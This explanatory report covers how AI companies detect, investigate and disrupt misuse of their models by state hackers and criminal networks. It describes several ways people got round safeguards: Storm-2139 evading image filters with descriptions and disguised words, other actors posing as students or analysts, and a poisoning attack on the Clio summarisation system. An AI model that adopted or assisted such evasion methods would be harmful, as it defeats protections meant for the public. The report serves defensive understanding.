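# Threat intelligence teams and the misuse of frontier AI models

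## What do responsible-AI review, catastrophic-risk testing and threat intelligence each do?

Threat intelligence teams at AI companies investigate people who use a released model to do harm. They try to identify them, close their accounts and share what they learn with other companies and governments. The practice became public in February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI named five state-affiliated hacking groups that had used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now regularly publish similar reports.

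AI companies do three kinds of safety work that bear on misuse. Responsible-AI review checks a product for fairness, privacy, reliability and sensitive uses, usually before launch. Catastrophic-risk testing is meant to find out, before release, whether a model could help someone cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or a large cyberattack. Threat intelligence involves finding, investigating and identifying hostile actors and sharing the results. The term "third safety function" is an analytical description of threat intelligence, and the companies do not use it as a name for these teams.

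### Responsible-AI review

Microsoft governs this work with the Responsible AI Standard, an internal policy it first wrote in 2019, revised in 2022 and rebuilt in 2026. The web page for Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* lists the six principles behind the standard: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The 2022 version required a team to start with an impact assessment, setting out how its system would affect people, organizations and society, and to get approval before development began (Microsoft, 2022).

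Microsoft's rebuilt Standard sorts the company's AI into models, platform services that customers build on, and finished applications. *Responsible AI in 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) describes core requirements that always apply and extra ones for particular scenarios. One such scenario is agents, which are systems that use other software to carry out a task in several steps.

At Microsoft, an employee who wants to launch a product answers a few factual questions, which determine the requirements it has to meet. The team then identifies the risks, tests for them, adds protections and goes through a review before release. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says that nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through this process between July 2025 and June 2026.

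Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, staffed by specialists in policy, governance and law, reviews some cases more closely through its Sensitive Uses program. A case qualifies if foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's examples are a system that sets priorities for access to health care, a factory safety alarm, and computer vision in public spaces where people might want to assemble. The program has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, over 450 of them in the year to June 2026.

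A responsible-AI review can end in a refusal. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that Microsoft turned down a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on body cameras and dash cams. A review can also change a product. The team built Copilot Health, a service that answers medical questions, to ask follow-up questions because users may leave things out. Someone who asks about calf pain, for example, may not mention a recent long-haul flight. That user means no harm. Reviewers also consider hostile users, but they do so in advance, as people whom a product of this type might attract.

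OpenAI's closest public counterpart to Microsoft's product-review standard is its *Usage policies* (2026), which set rules more for customers than for the company's own product teams. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not appear to publish a similar standard.

### Catastrophic-risk testing

Here the thing under examination is the model itself, whatever product it ends up in. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a revision of a document from the previous year, lays out the procedure. Microsoft tracks five capabilities:

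- significant help to someone who wants to build and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- significant help with highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks
- autonomous completion of expert-level tasks, including AI research
- the ability to undermine human control of the model
- the ability to distort people's beliefs or behavior at scale

The help in the first two items is usually called *uplift*, meaning how much more harm an actor can do with the model than without it.

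Microsoft's testing starts with benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and advanced software engineering, that the company regards as precursors of dangerous ones. It runs these benchmarks during a model's initial training, at two later points in development, before deployment, and at least every six months after that. It uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, because a test that every strong model passes cannot show which of them is stronger.

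If a model reaches frontier level in screening, evaluators assess it more deeply and try to find the most it can do. They may train it further on the dangerous task, connect it to tools, or run several copies together. Their efforts should match the resources of the attackers they have in mind. They also consider what those attackers could get elsewhere, including from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run where the developer can't monitor them. Then they rate the model low, medium, high or critical on the capability being tested.

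For cyberattacks, the rating depends on whom the model helps and what it helps them do. A model is rated medium if it helps an unskilled person choose targets and plan a simple phishing attack but doesn't carry it out. It is rated high if it gives someone of low to medium skill meaningful help with a highly disruptive attack, for instance by discovering a chain of previously unknown flaws. One way a model can be rated critical is by enabling experts with ample resources to develop new and effective ways to break into hardened targets.

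Microsoft can follow its ordinary rules to deploy a model rated low or medium. A model rated high or critical needs more safeguards and a second assessment, and its rating must fall to medium or low before release. Microsoft has committed to pausing development and deployment if it cannot lower the rating. Executive officers or their delegates make the final decision.

Microsoft's framework sets no thresholds yet for loss of control or manipulation, and the company says it is still researching how to test for them. The framework covers only the frontier models that Microsoft develops and models that it retrains using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If Microsoft builds a product on another company's unaltered model, that company is largely responsible for the catastrophic-risk testing.

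Anthropic works under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, which provides for published reports on the risks of its models and for outside review of them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the same role at OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

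### Threat intelligence

Threat intelligence is older than language models. It comes from computer security, where analysts track the groups or individuals behind attacks, known as threat actors, sometimes for many years. They record how each actor works and what traces it leaves, such as the servers it rents, the false identities it uses and the malicious software it writes. When a new attack has enough in common with an old one, analysts may conclude that the same people are behind both. This conclusion, given with a stated degree of confidence, is called an attribution.

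In February 2024 Microsoft was tracking more than 300 threat actors, including 160 state groups and 50 ransomware groups, which typically lock up a victim's data and demand payment. One Iranian group, which Microsoft calls Crimson Sandstorm, had been active since at least 2017, and researchers knew it partly by its custom malware, which took commands through email. Other security firms track overlapping groups under different names, such as Imperial Kitten. Analysts can still compare attackers' methods because many use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.

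An AI company can see the actor's own requests, which these analysts seldom could. Analysts often discover malware and servers only once an attack is under way. If the company keeps records, a request to a chatbot to polish a phishing email leaves evidence before any victim receives the email. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that investigates real cases of misuse of Claude, identifies the people responsible where the evidence allows, and bans the accounts involved.

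| | Responsible-AI review | Catastrophic-risk testing | Threat intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Will this product work fairly and safely for the people it affects? | Could this model give someone the means to cause mass harm? | Who is using the model to do harm, and how? |
| **Object** | Product | Model | User, or a group of users |
| **Moment** | Mostly before launch | During development and before release, with repeats | After release |
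| **Evidence** | Intended uses, product tests, user research | Benchmarks, adversarial tests, attack scenarios | Requests and answers, account activity, servers, malware, tips |
| **Staff** | Policy and legal specialists, product teams, testers | Evaluators, weapons and cyber experts, executives | Investigators |
| **Action** | Change, restrict or refuse a use | Add safeguards, limit or halt release | Ban accounts, warn others, improve safeguards |

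The boundaries are less clear than the table suggests, especially in timing. Microsoft's responsible-AI program now continues after launch. In 2025 the company's Security Response Center received over 11,000 submissions about possible problems, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also includes abuse monitoring among the safeguards for a released model. The functions differ more clearly in what they examine, since neither responsible-AI review nor catastrophic-risk testing is meant to follow a particular person from one account to the next.

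### One coding assistant under three kinds of scrutiny

Suppose Microsoft trains a new model and builds a coding assistant on it. The assistant reads a customer's code, writes changes and runs commands on the customer's computer.

Product reviewers would probably treat the assistant as a sensitive use, as they did with Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings. They would notice that a stranger could hide an instruction in code and that the assistant might obey it, which is called prompt injection. They would also look for unreliable code and for access to files the customer didn't mean to share. The remedies are fairly ordinary. Microsoft requires a user's permission before Cowork sends or modifies anything, and its own engineers put code from GitHub Copilot, an existing coding assistant, through the same reviews and security scans as other code.

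Capability testers would assess the model rather than the product. Its software engineering scores would trigger the deeper assessment, where they might find that it can discover unknown flaws in well-defended software and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the company's Astra model can do this across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, given the right tools and access. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its critical level for cybersecurity. The testers of the imagined model would ask for monitoring and stronger refusals, and perhaps for a first release to trusted customers only. They would still not know which customers would carry out attacks, or against whom.

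Six weeks after launch, one customer asks the assistant to list every machine on a network, repair a program that copies saved passwords, and make the program smaller. A security tester with the network owner's permission might ask for the same things. An investigator who reads further into the account sees that the network belongs to a hospital, and that the program sends the passwords to a server that analysts already associate with a ransomware group. With this evidence, the investigator can ban the account, look for other accounts that mention the same server, and warn the hospital. But the same investigator would probably never notice that the assistant writes insecure code for honest customers, and would have no evidence of a dangerous ability in the model that nobody had yet tried to use.

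### Investigators and automated safeguards

The hospital case needs a person, but no team could read everything that users send to a popular model, so software screens it first. Automated detectors called classifiers label requests or answers as likely to break the rules, and may block them immediately.

An October 2024 plan on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) shows how such detectors can work together. One set would score the request and the answer in real time, updating the score as the model writes. Another would run afterwards, when it would no longer delay the user. In this second set, a small, cheap model would scan the content and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Human reviewers would handle the hard cases. The plan was non-binding and concerned the most severe risks, particularly chemical and biological weapons, so it describes a possible design but doesn't establish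 what runs today.

A classifier of this type evaluates content, so it has little basis for treating the security tester and the ransomware group differently if they type the same words. An investigator assesses the actor, drawing on many conversations and on evidence from outside them. At Anthropic, a case can begin with the detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners or public sources. An investigation can therefore start without a classifier alarm, and a blocked request or a banned account does not by itself show that anyone investigated. Anthropic also uses its investigators' findings to change the classifiers, so a method that one group used may set off an alarm when the next group tries it.

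Investigators also depend on software because they can examine only what a system has recorded. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the standard audit log. Microsoft then searched more than 90 million security logs and found no evidence of harm to customers. It could run that search because a separate logging system had captured the activity the audit log missed.

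## What did Microsoft and OpenAI report in February 2024?

On February 14, 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI each published a post about five hacking groups from Russia, North Korea, Iran and China. The investigation drew on both companies' records and brought threat intelligence teams' work on AI misuse to public attention. Microsoft supplied most of the detail. OpenAI's shorter post, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), announced that the company had terminated the accounts it had identified.

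### The five groups

Microsoft names state hacking groups after weather, and the second word of each name shows the country: Blizzard for Russia, Sleet for North Korea, Sandstorm for Iran and Typhoon for China.

Forest Blizzard, which other researchers call APT28 or Fancy Bear, works for Russian military intelligence, the GRU. It asked the models about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, and Microsoft thought the answers might support conventional military operations in Ukraine. It also wanted help with basic scripting tasks, such as handling files or running several processes at once.

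Emerald Sleet, also known as Kimsuky, is a group that spies for North Korea on experts who study the country. In 2023 it posed as universities and charities and wrote to experts to get their views on foreign policy. Its requests to OpenAI's models closely fit that work. It asked which think tanks, government bodies and experts dealt with defense or North Korea's nuclear program, and it generated text probably meant for spear phishing, which is deceptive email tailored to a particular person. It also asked about Follina, a publicly known flaw in a Microsoft diagnostic tool.

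Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, came closer to asking for parts of an attack. The group generated phishing emails, including one made to look as if it came from an international development agency and another meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built. It also sought code that would escape detection on a computer it had broken into, and asked how to turn off antivirus software.

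Charcoal Typhoon is a Chinese group that attacks governments, universities, and communications and energy companies, mostly in Taiwan, Thailand, Mongolia, Malaysia, France and Nepal. It used the models to research companies and security tools, debug code, and translate messages that were probably meant to win a target's trust. It also asked about advanced commands and deeper access to a system, which an intruder needs after getting in.

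The other Chinese group, Salmon Typhoon, has a history of targeting US defense contractors. Throughout 2023 it used the models much like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies, notable individuals, US influence and other hacking groups. It also used them to translate technical papers and look up common ways to hide a running process. When it asked for code that might have had a malicious purpose, the model refused. Microsoft described no other refusal in its account of the five groups.

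Few of these requests look dangerous in isolation, and a classifier would have had little basis for flagging a question about radar imaging. Tom Burt, Microsoft's vice president for customer security, told Reuters, "We really saw them just using this technology like any other user" (Satter, *Microsoft says it caught hackers from China, Russia and Iran*).

### How the two companies found them

Microsoft started with the more than 300 threat actors it was already tracking. Microsoft's *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI* (2024), published the same day, reports that the company received more than 65 trillion security signals a day from sources such as its cloud services and its customers' computers. Analysts collected activity from infrastructure they had already linked to a group and passed that activity to OpenAI, which then looked for misuse on its own platform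 and closed the accounts it found. Neither company published the servers or account names involved.

Microsoft and OpenAI had different information about the users. OpenAI could see what an account's user had typed and how the model had answered, but it could not have learned from a question about satellite protocols that the person asking worked for the GRU. Microsoft could recognize a GRU server because it had watched attacks on its customers for years, but it would not normally have had the conversations in an account held directly with OpenAI. The division was not complete, because Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. The companies did not say how much of the activity went through Azure and how much through OpenAI directly.

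A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under a post also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, doubted that OpenAI would have found the groups by itself. This was a guess, but the order of events supports it. OpenAI did, however, have its own investigators, who used its models to pursue leads.

Later cases also depended on outside leads. In May 2024 a source warned OpenAI that a suspected Chinese group was sending malicious emails to OpenAI employees. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes how investigators traced the infrastructure behind the emails and found ChatGPT accounts using it too. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder hidden access, which received its commands through an OpenAI service. Microsoft's incident responders analyzed the backdoor and told OpenAI, which identified and disabled the account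 and access key that it believed the attacker had used.

### Microsoft's four principles

Along with the findings, Microsoft announced four principles for dealing with state hackers, state-backed manipulators and criminal syndicates that use AI:

- **Act.** If Microsoft detects such an actor using its AI services, it will disrupt the activity, for instance by disabling accounts or limiting access.
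- **Notify other providers.** If it detects the actor using another company's AI, it will promptly tell that company and share the relevant data.
- **Collaborate.** It will regularly exchange information with others about how threat actors use AI.
- **Be transparent.** It will tell the public what it has found and what it has done, "as appropriate."

The first principle excludes people regardless of what they are doing. Burt told Satter that Microsoft did not want the actors it tracks to have the technology, even if they had broken no law or term of service. Forest Blizzard could therefore lose an account even if it used it only for harmless translation. Such a rule is useful against groups that behave like ordinary users, but it depends heavily on correct attribution, because a customer mistaken for a state hacker could not use the innocence of their requests as a defense. The ban did not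 extend to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, although several of the groups had been using the models to look things up.

Notification is probably the most useful principle for the wider industry, because Microsoft sees traces of attackers who use models it does not run. The principle puts no obligation on the company that receives the warning, which checks the evidence and decides how to respond under its own policies. OpenAI made a similar commitment to exchange information and also promised public reports "when warranted."

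### A vocabulary for attacks that use language models

Microsoft also proposed nine terms for attackers' uses of language models. It wanted to add them to ATT&CK, which the nonprofit MITRE maintains, or to ATLAS, MITRE's companion catalogue of threats to AI systems. The table lists the terms alongside the activity that Microsoft attributed to each group.

| Proposed term | What the actor uses the model for | Groups |
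|---|---|---|
| LLM-informed reconnaissance | Learning about technologies and possible weaknesses | All except Crimson Sandstorm |
| LLM-enhanced scripting techniques | Writing or improving scripts | All five |
| LLM-supported social engineering | Translating and writing messages that manipulate people | Emerald Sleet, Crimson Sandstorm, Charcoal Typhoon |
| LLM-assisted vulnerability research | Understanding and finding flaws in software | Emerald Sleet |
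| LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion | Making malicious activity blend in with normal traffic | Crimson Sandstorm |
| LLM-aided development | Building tools and programs, including malware | None |
| LLM-optimized payload crafting | Refining the code that an attack delivers | None |
| LLM-directed security feature bypass | Getting around controls such as two-factor authentication | None |
| LLM-advised resource development | Developing and modifying tools, and planning operations | None |

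Four of the nine terms have no example among the five groups, because Microsoft also included misuse it thought possible. The list omits two labels that Microsoft had used to describe the groups, one for commands given after a break-in and one for technical translation.

In its SweetSpecter case, OpenAI sorted twelve kinds of request under the new terms, but the boundaries between the categories were loose. OpenAI filed questions about specific known flaws under reconnaissance, while Microsoft had filed Emerald Sleet's questions about Follina under vulnerability research. Case counts by label therefore can't be reliably combined across the two companies.

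ATT&CK itself is coarser, with reconnaissance, scripting, phishing text and malicious code all covered by a single entry called "Artificial Intelligence," one of several things that an attacker may obtain before an attack. MITRE created the entry on March 11, 2024, according to the copy in Y-Security's *T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence* (2024). MITRE warns in it that organizations cannot easily prevent this technique because it happens outside the systems they control. For example, a hospital's security staff will not see an attacker asking a chatbot about the hospital's software, but the chatbot's provider might.

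### How much the reassuring findings can bear

Microsoft and OpenAI had not seen these groups develop any "particularly novel or unique" attack technique by using AI. Microsoft added that the companies had found no significant attacks using the models they monitored closely. OpenAI said the activity was consistent with earlier tests by outside experts, in which GPT-4, its leading model at the time, gave attackers only limited help beyond what publicly available non-AI tools offered.

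The positive evidence is fairly good, because two companies with different records agreed on who the groups were and what they had asked for. The negative findings are weaker, largely because the search began with infrastructure Microsoft already knew, which could lead only to actors it already knew. The search would miss a new group. It was also least likely to find the most careful users, and would have missed Forest Blizzard if the group had rented a new server and opened an account under an identity not linked to it.

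Burt and Bob Rotsted, who led cybersecurity threat intelligence at OpenAI, also declined to tell Satter how much activity they had seen or how many accounts they had suspended. The posts omit how many of the 300 tracked actors the companies searched for and how many searches found nothing. Five groups found in five searches would suggest that nearly every state hacking unit was using ChatGPT, while five in 300 would suggest that use was either rare or well concealed. Microsoft called the five a sample chosen to illustrate techniques, so the count is weak evidence of how common the practice was.

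The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Microsoft: Russia, China increasingly using AI to escalate cyberattacks on the US* reports that Microsoft identified more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries creating fake content with AI in July 2025, over twice as many as in July 2024. Better detection could account for part of the rise.

The statement is also limited to models that the companies "monitor closely", which excludes other developers' models and open-weight models running on an attacker's own machines. Some actors move between providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes operations, apparently from China, that used or tried to use both OpenAI's models and those of another US lab.

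Finally, the companies could not tell from a request what its sender did with the answer. They judged that some text was likely meant for phishing, but they did not trace any generated email to a victim. Microsoft was unusually well placed to find such a link because it also defends many of the likely victims, so the fact that it reported none is some evidence that there was none. However, it did not say what would have made an attack "significant."

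### Reactions

Rotsted told Satter that this was one of the first times, if not the first, that an AI company had publicly discussed how attackers used its technology. Many security specialists were more struck by how the companies knew what the hackers had done than by what the hackers did. In *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools*, Schneier (2024) argued that the companies could have learned this only by spying on chatbot sessions. Some readers objected. One compared the practice to an email provider scanning for spam, and another suggested that the companies might have detected the hackers by other means before examining their AI use.

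Microsoft's description of its method supports the second reader on where the search began. It does not refute Schneier's point, because no one could describe a request for an email aimed at prominent feminists without access to the request. In June 2024, Schneier and Barath Raghavan's essay *Online Privacy and Overfishing* addressed the reply that cloud companies obviously monitor their users. They compared it to a mistake in fisheries science, where each generation of researchers took the depleted stocks of its own youth as normal and so missed the full decline. In their view, monitoring is not necessarily acceptable just because people expect it.

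Gary McGraw, a computer security veteran, questioned Microsoft's motives, asking why the company did not build more secure models "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create." Microsoft had promoted its Copilot for Security product in the same post. Bajak (2024), in *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use*, reported McGraw's comment and one from Edward Amoroso, a former security chief at AT&T, who thought the threat might not be obvious yet but expected language models to become one of the most powerful weapons of every state's military. China's embassy in Washington rejected the allegations as "groundless smears."

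### The lawsuit against Storm-2139

In July 2024, five months after the disclosure, Microsoft found a case that began with a stolen API key rather than a known attacker. An API key is the code that identifies a customer's software to an online service. According to Microsoft, its AI incident team noticed that someone had stolen a customer's key and was using it to create sexualized images of celebrities. The team revoked the key, then saw more stolen keys appear on an anonymous message board.

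Customers had left the keys exposed on public websites, where the network that Microsoft now calls Storm-2139 collected them. Banning accounts, the usual remedy, was less useful here because each request came through the account of a customer whose key had been stolen. The account's registration details gave no information about the culprit, and a ban would have cut off a legitimate customer. Anyone with more stolen keys could also switch to another one.

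Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted them and sold access at different prices; and users, who used them to make images. A relay server concealed the traffic. When a filter rejected a celebrity's name, some users described the person's appearance instead, and others disguised forbidden words with subscripts. Microsoft says it has since dealt with these methods. It also found that the tools worked against other companies' AI services.

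On December 19, 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The suit cites computer fraud, copyright and racketeering laws, among others, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the company expected the site to yield evidence about who was involved and how they made money.

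The lawsuit also produced evidence after the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, when members of the network argued about it on channels that Microsoft was monitoring. Some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and others emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members. In February Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It withheld the names of two people in the United States to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, and said it was preparing referrals to law enforcement in several countries.

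Microsoft presented the infighting as a sign of deterrence, but quarrels within one network cannot show whether others gave up. They are better evidence that a lawsuit can help identify people. The case also shows a limit of the February 2024 method, because starting from tracked state groups would have given investigators no reason to look for people making images with legitimate customers' keys.

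### What Microsoft revised in March 2026

Two years after the disclosure, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) described a much deeper reliance on AI. Its main examples are Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet, Microsoft's names for North Koreans who get remote technology jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

Jasper Sleet used AI at nearly every stage of the deception. It asked for lists of names from a particular culture and matching email formats, then for summaries of job advertisements so that it could tailor a false résumé to each. It used a face-swapping application to put workers' faces into stolen identity documents and voice-changing software to disguise their accents in interviews. Once hired, the workers used chatbots to answer colleagues and write code. A request for help with an email is as innocuous as anything in the 2024 cases, but here such requests helped impostors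 stay employed.

Coral Sleet made more technical use of AI. It used AI coding tools to write and rewrite malware, and AI agents to help create fake company websites, set up servers and test malicious programs. Microsoft found signs of AI coding in the malware, including green check marks to indicate success and conversational comments like those coding assistants often leave.

In this research, Microsoft described AI as part of attackers' normal work, from researching software flaws to sorting stolen data and working out ransom demands, whereas in 2024 groups had seemed to be trying out a new technology. Safeguards also looked less reliable. A model had refused Salmon Typhoon's request for suspicious code in 2024, but by 2026 Coral Sleet had bypassed a model's safeguards to generate malicious programs, and other actors were claiming to be security analysts or students to get answers.

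The finding of no significant attacks is also out of date, since Microsoft later said AI played a role in sustained, large-scale abuse of access to companies. It had disrupted thousands of accounts associated with the fraudulent workers. But Microsoft did not measure how much AI added to what these schemes achieved, so the evidence that they used AI heavily is stronger than the evidence that AI made them more effective.

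Microsoft's judgment about novelty had not changed by March 2026, when it still saw AI mostly speeding up familiar methods, with people choosing the targets and deciding when to attack. It repeated the point in its annual *Digital Defense Report* that October, although by then AI had shortened some stages of an attack from days to minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (2026).

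The March research soon needed updating on agents. Microsoft had seen only early experiments with them and thought that unreliability was holding attackers back. In November, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described attackers who used an agent system to search the code-hosting site GitHub for exposed application credentials. Their agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the victims' organizations.

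## How does a misuse investigation work?

In February 2024 the search for misuse began with servers that Microsoft had already linked to known hackers. Investigators often start with much less, perhaps one odd request or a suspicious website. Anthropic divides the work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Real cases don't follow this order so neatly. For instance, a team that finds a server while investigating may go back to detection to look for more accounts.

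### Three ways a case begins

A case can start with an automated flag. In May 2026, a classifier at Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering a virus. Anthropic investigated because the application described apparently civilian researchers who would do the work at a military institute. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models.

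With a flag, software makes the first decision, and it can miss harm that a user has spread over several innocent-looking conversations.

An investigation that begins with a tip, by contrast, has a suspect from the start. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI told Anthropic about an actor who had returned to its platform, and Anthropic then found a related account producing political posts in Kenya. OpenAI also banned accounts connected with a suspected Cambodian scam after a lead from Meta. The team has to decide how far to trust a tip, since the informant may be wrong about who is involved.

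Investigators can also start with harmful output found in the open. In September 2025, Google discovered malware it named HONESTCUE. The malware sent a fixed request to Google's Gemini model, received code in reply and ran it on the victim's machine. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the request would probably not look malicious to anyone who didn't know about the malware.

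Anthropic's example is a network of about 70 websites posing as local newsrooms. On September 11, 2025, they published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. But text on a website does not show which account produced it, so investigators have to match it with the model's stored answers or find another link, such as a shared server.

### Why most alarms are false

When malicious accounts are rare, even a very good automated detector can flag mostly innocent ones. Suppose a hypothetical service has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 900 malicious accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones.

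The detector finds 900 malicious accounts. It also flags 0.1% of 99,999,000 innocent ones, or about 100,000. The share of flags that are correct is therefore

900 ÷ (900 + 99,999) ≈ 0.9%.

Fewer than 1% of flagged accounts are malicious, even though the detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent users. Innocent users so outnumber offenders that the false flags far outnumber the correct ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

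A second review can help. If it keeps 95% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones, about 855 malicious accounts and 1,000 innocent ones remain. An investigator can work with a list like that, but a company that banned everyone on it would cut off more innocent customers than malicious ones. The two stages would also have missed 145 of the original 1,000 offenders, 100 at the first and 45 at the second.

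| Invented example | Malicious accounts | Innocent accounts | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| After the detector | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second review | 855 | about 1,000 | 46% |
| Tip list | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Tip list after the same review | 475 | 5 | 99% |

Now suppose that a partner sends the company a list of 1,000 accounts, half of them malicious. Even before review, the list has a slightly higher proportion of malicious accounts than the company got by screening 100 million accounts twice. If the second review works equally well on this list, 475 malicious accounts and five innocent ones remain. However, the company can find at most 500 of the 1,000 offenders this way, and only those the partner already suspected.

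At 15 minutes per account, the second review of the detector's 100,900 flags would take about 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. The example also assumes that the reviewer can recognize the detector's mistakes. If both confuse security testers with hackers, the review will keep many more false flags. If it kept 10% of them instead of 1%, only about 8% of the remaining accounts would be malicious.

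### Searching for patterns without reading every conversation

Classifiers mostly look for kinds of harm that someone has anticipated. Anthropic built a system called Clio partly to find the others. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private information.
2. The system converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and groups answers whose numbers are close together.
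3. Another model writes a title and summary for each group.
4. The system arranges the groups into broader categories, which an analyst can explore on a map without reading the conversations.

Clio uses four safeguards to protect privacy. Models must leave out private details both when they summarize a conversation and when they describe a group. The system drops groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model then checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private. In Anthropic's audit of 5,000 conversations, no group description contained private data. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio sorted them into broad categories with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

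Clio is particularly useful against coordinated misuse. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that were writing search engine spam with the free version of Claude. One request for an article full of search terms is unremarkable, but many similar requests from different accounts form a visible group. Analysts can also color the map by classifier score. A harmless group with high scores may explain a large batch of false flags, and a harmful group with low scores may be misuse that the classifier is missing.

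Clio can point investigators toward a network, but it is a poor way to find one careful person. It drops small groups to avoid identifying individuals, so a lone attacker with an unusual project may not show up. The usage results that Tamkin and colleagues published also left out business customers and customers with zero data retention, whose requests and answers the provider doesn't keep.

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. In August 2026 the company presented a pilot that let outside researchers run studies with it, and an outside audit found no way to identify a user. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that exposed private information in a local copy of Clio, run on real chats mixed with invented medical ones. An attacker who knew a target's age, gender and one symptom could add conversations that made the system reveal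 the target's illness in the published summary. This worked in up to 65% of cases, and the attacker was almost never wrong when it did. The model that checks for private information missed major leaks.

The experiment did not use Anthropic's live system, and an attacker would need to both add conversations and see the summaries. The risk is lower when investigators keep the summaries inside the company than when researchers publish them. Anthropic told Annamalai and colleagues that it was exploring better filters and tighter access, but they doubt that this will be enough without a mathematical guarantee.

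Differential privacy offers such a guarantee by limiting how much adding or removing one record can change the likelihood of any result. *Urania* (2025) applies it to chatbot use. The system adds random noise to the sizes of groups and to counts of their keywords, and a model then writes the summaries from the keywords alone. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) notes that Urania's formal analysis covers one conversation at a time, so someone with many conversations has weaker protection.

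Stronger privacy makes these tools safer for studying general use but less useful for finding rare offenders. If one conversation hardly affects the results, they can hardly show that one person asked for help with an attack. A company that wants to find such people still has to let a person or a model examine individual accounts.

### What investigators can see

Once a lead looks serious, an investigator reads the account's activity to work out what the user was doing and how. Scattered requests start to make sense when read together. In one Anthropic case, a procurement manager in Moscow asked Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for price quotes. Any purchasing department might ask for the same, but this user had also written briefings explaining how to get restricted European goods into Russia through other countries.

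The investigator decides whether the evidence amounts to misuse, but that evidence can be misleading because users lie and boast. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a ChatGPT user who said they worked for China's Propaganda Department, a claim OpenAI could not confirm. Stolen API keys, like those in the Storm-2139 case, can also lead investigators to the wrong person.

OpenAI's investigators belong to its Intelligence and Investigations team. Its job advertisement *Technical Abuse Investigator* describes a mix of detective work and data analysis. Investigators write database queries and small programs that colleagues can reuse, and they look into activity that existing safeguards don't cover. They take turns being on call for emergencies, when they may have to brief senior leaders quickly. Another advertisement covers violence and terrorism, including urgent threats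 to life, which investigators handle with policy, legal and integrity teams.

OpenAI can compare what an actor generated with what later appeared online. In one suspected Chinese operation, its investigators counted 220 comments that the accounts had written about a Pakistani activist, and the TikTok video they were meant for displayed 199. This is good evidence that most of the apparent audience was fake. The method is less useful for private emails, because OpenAI can see them being written but usually can't see them being sent.

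Google Threat Intelligence Group has a wider view because it tracks hacking campaigns as well as Gemini users. In late 2025, an actor it calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses. Google soon saw the same actor target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defense sector. Microsoft and OpenAI reported no link this direct in February 2024. The link still does not show that Gemini was necessary, since the actor might have found the addresses another way.

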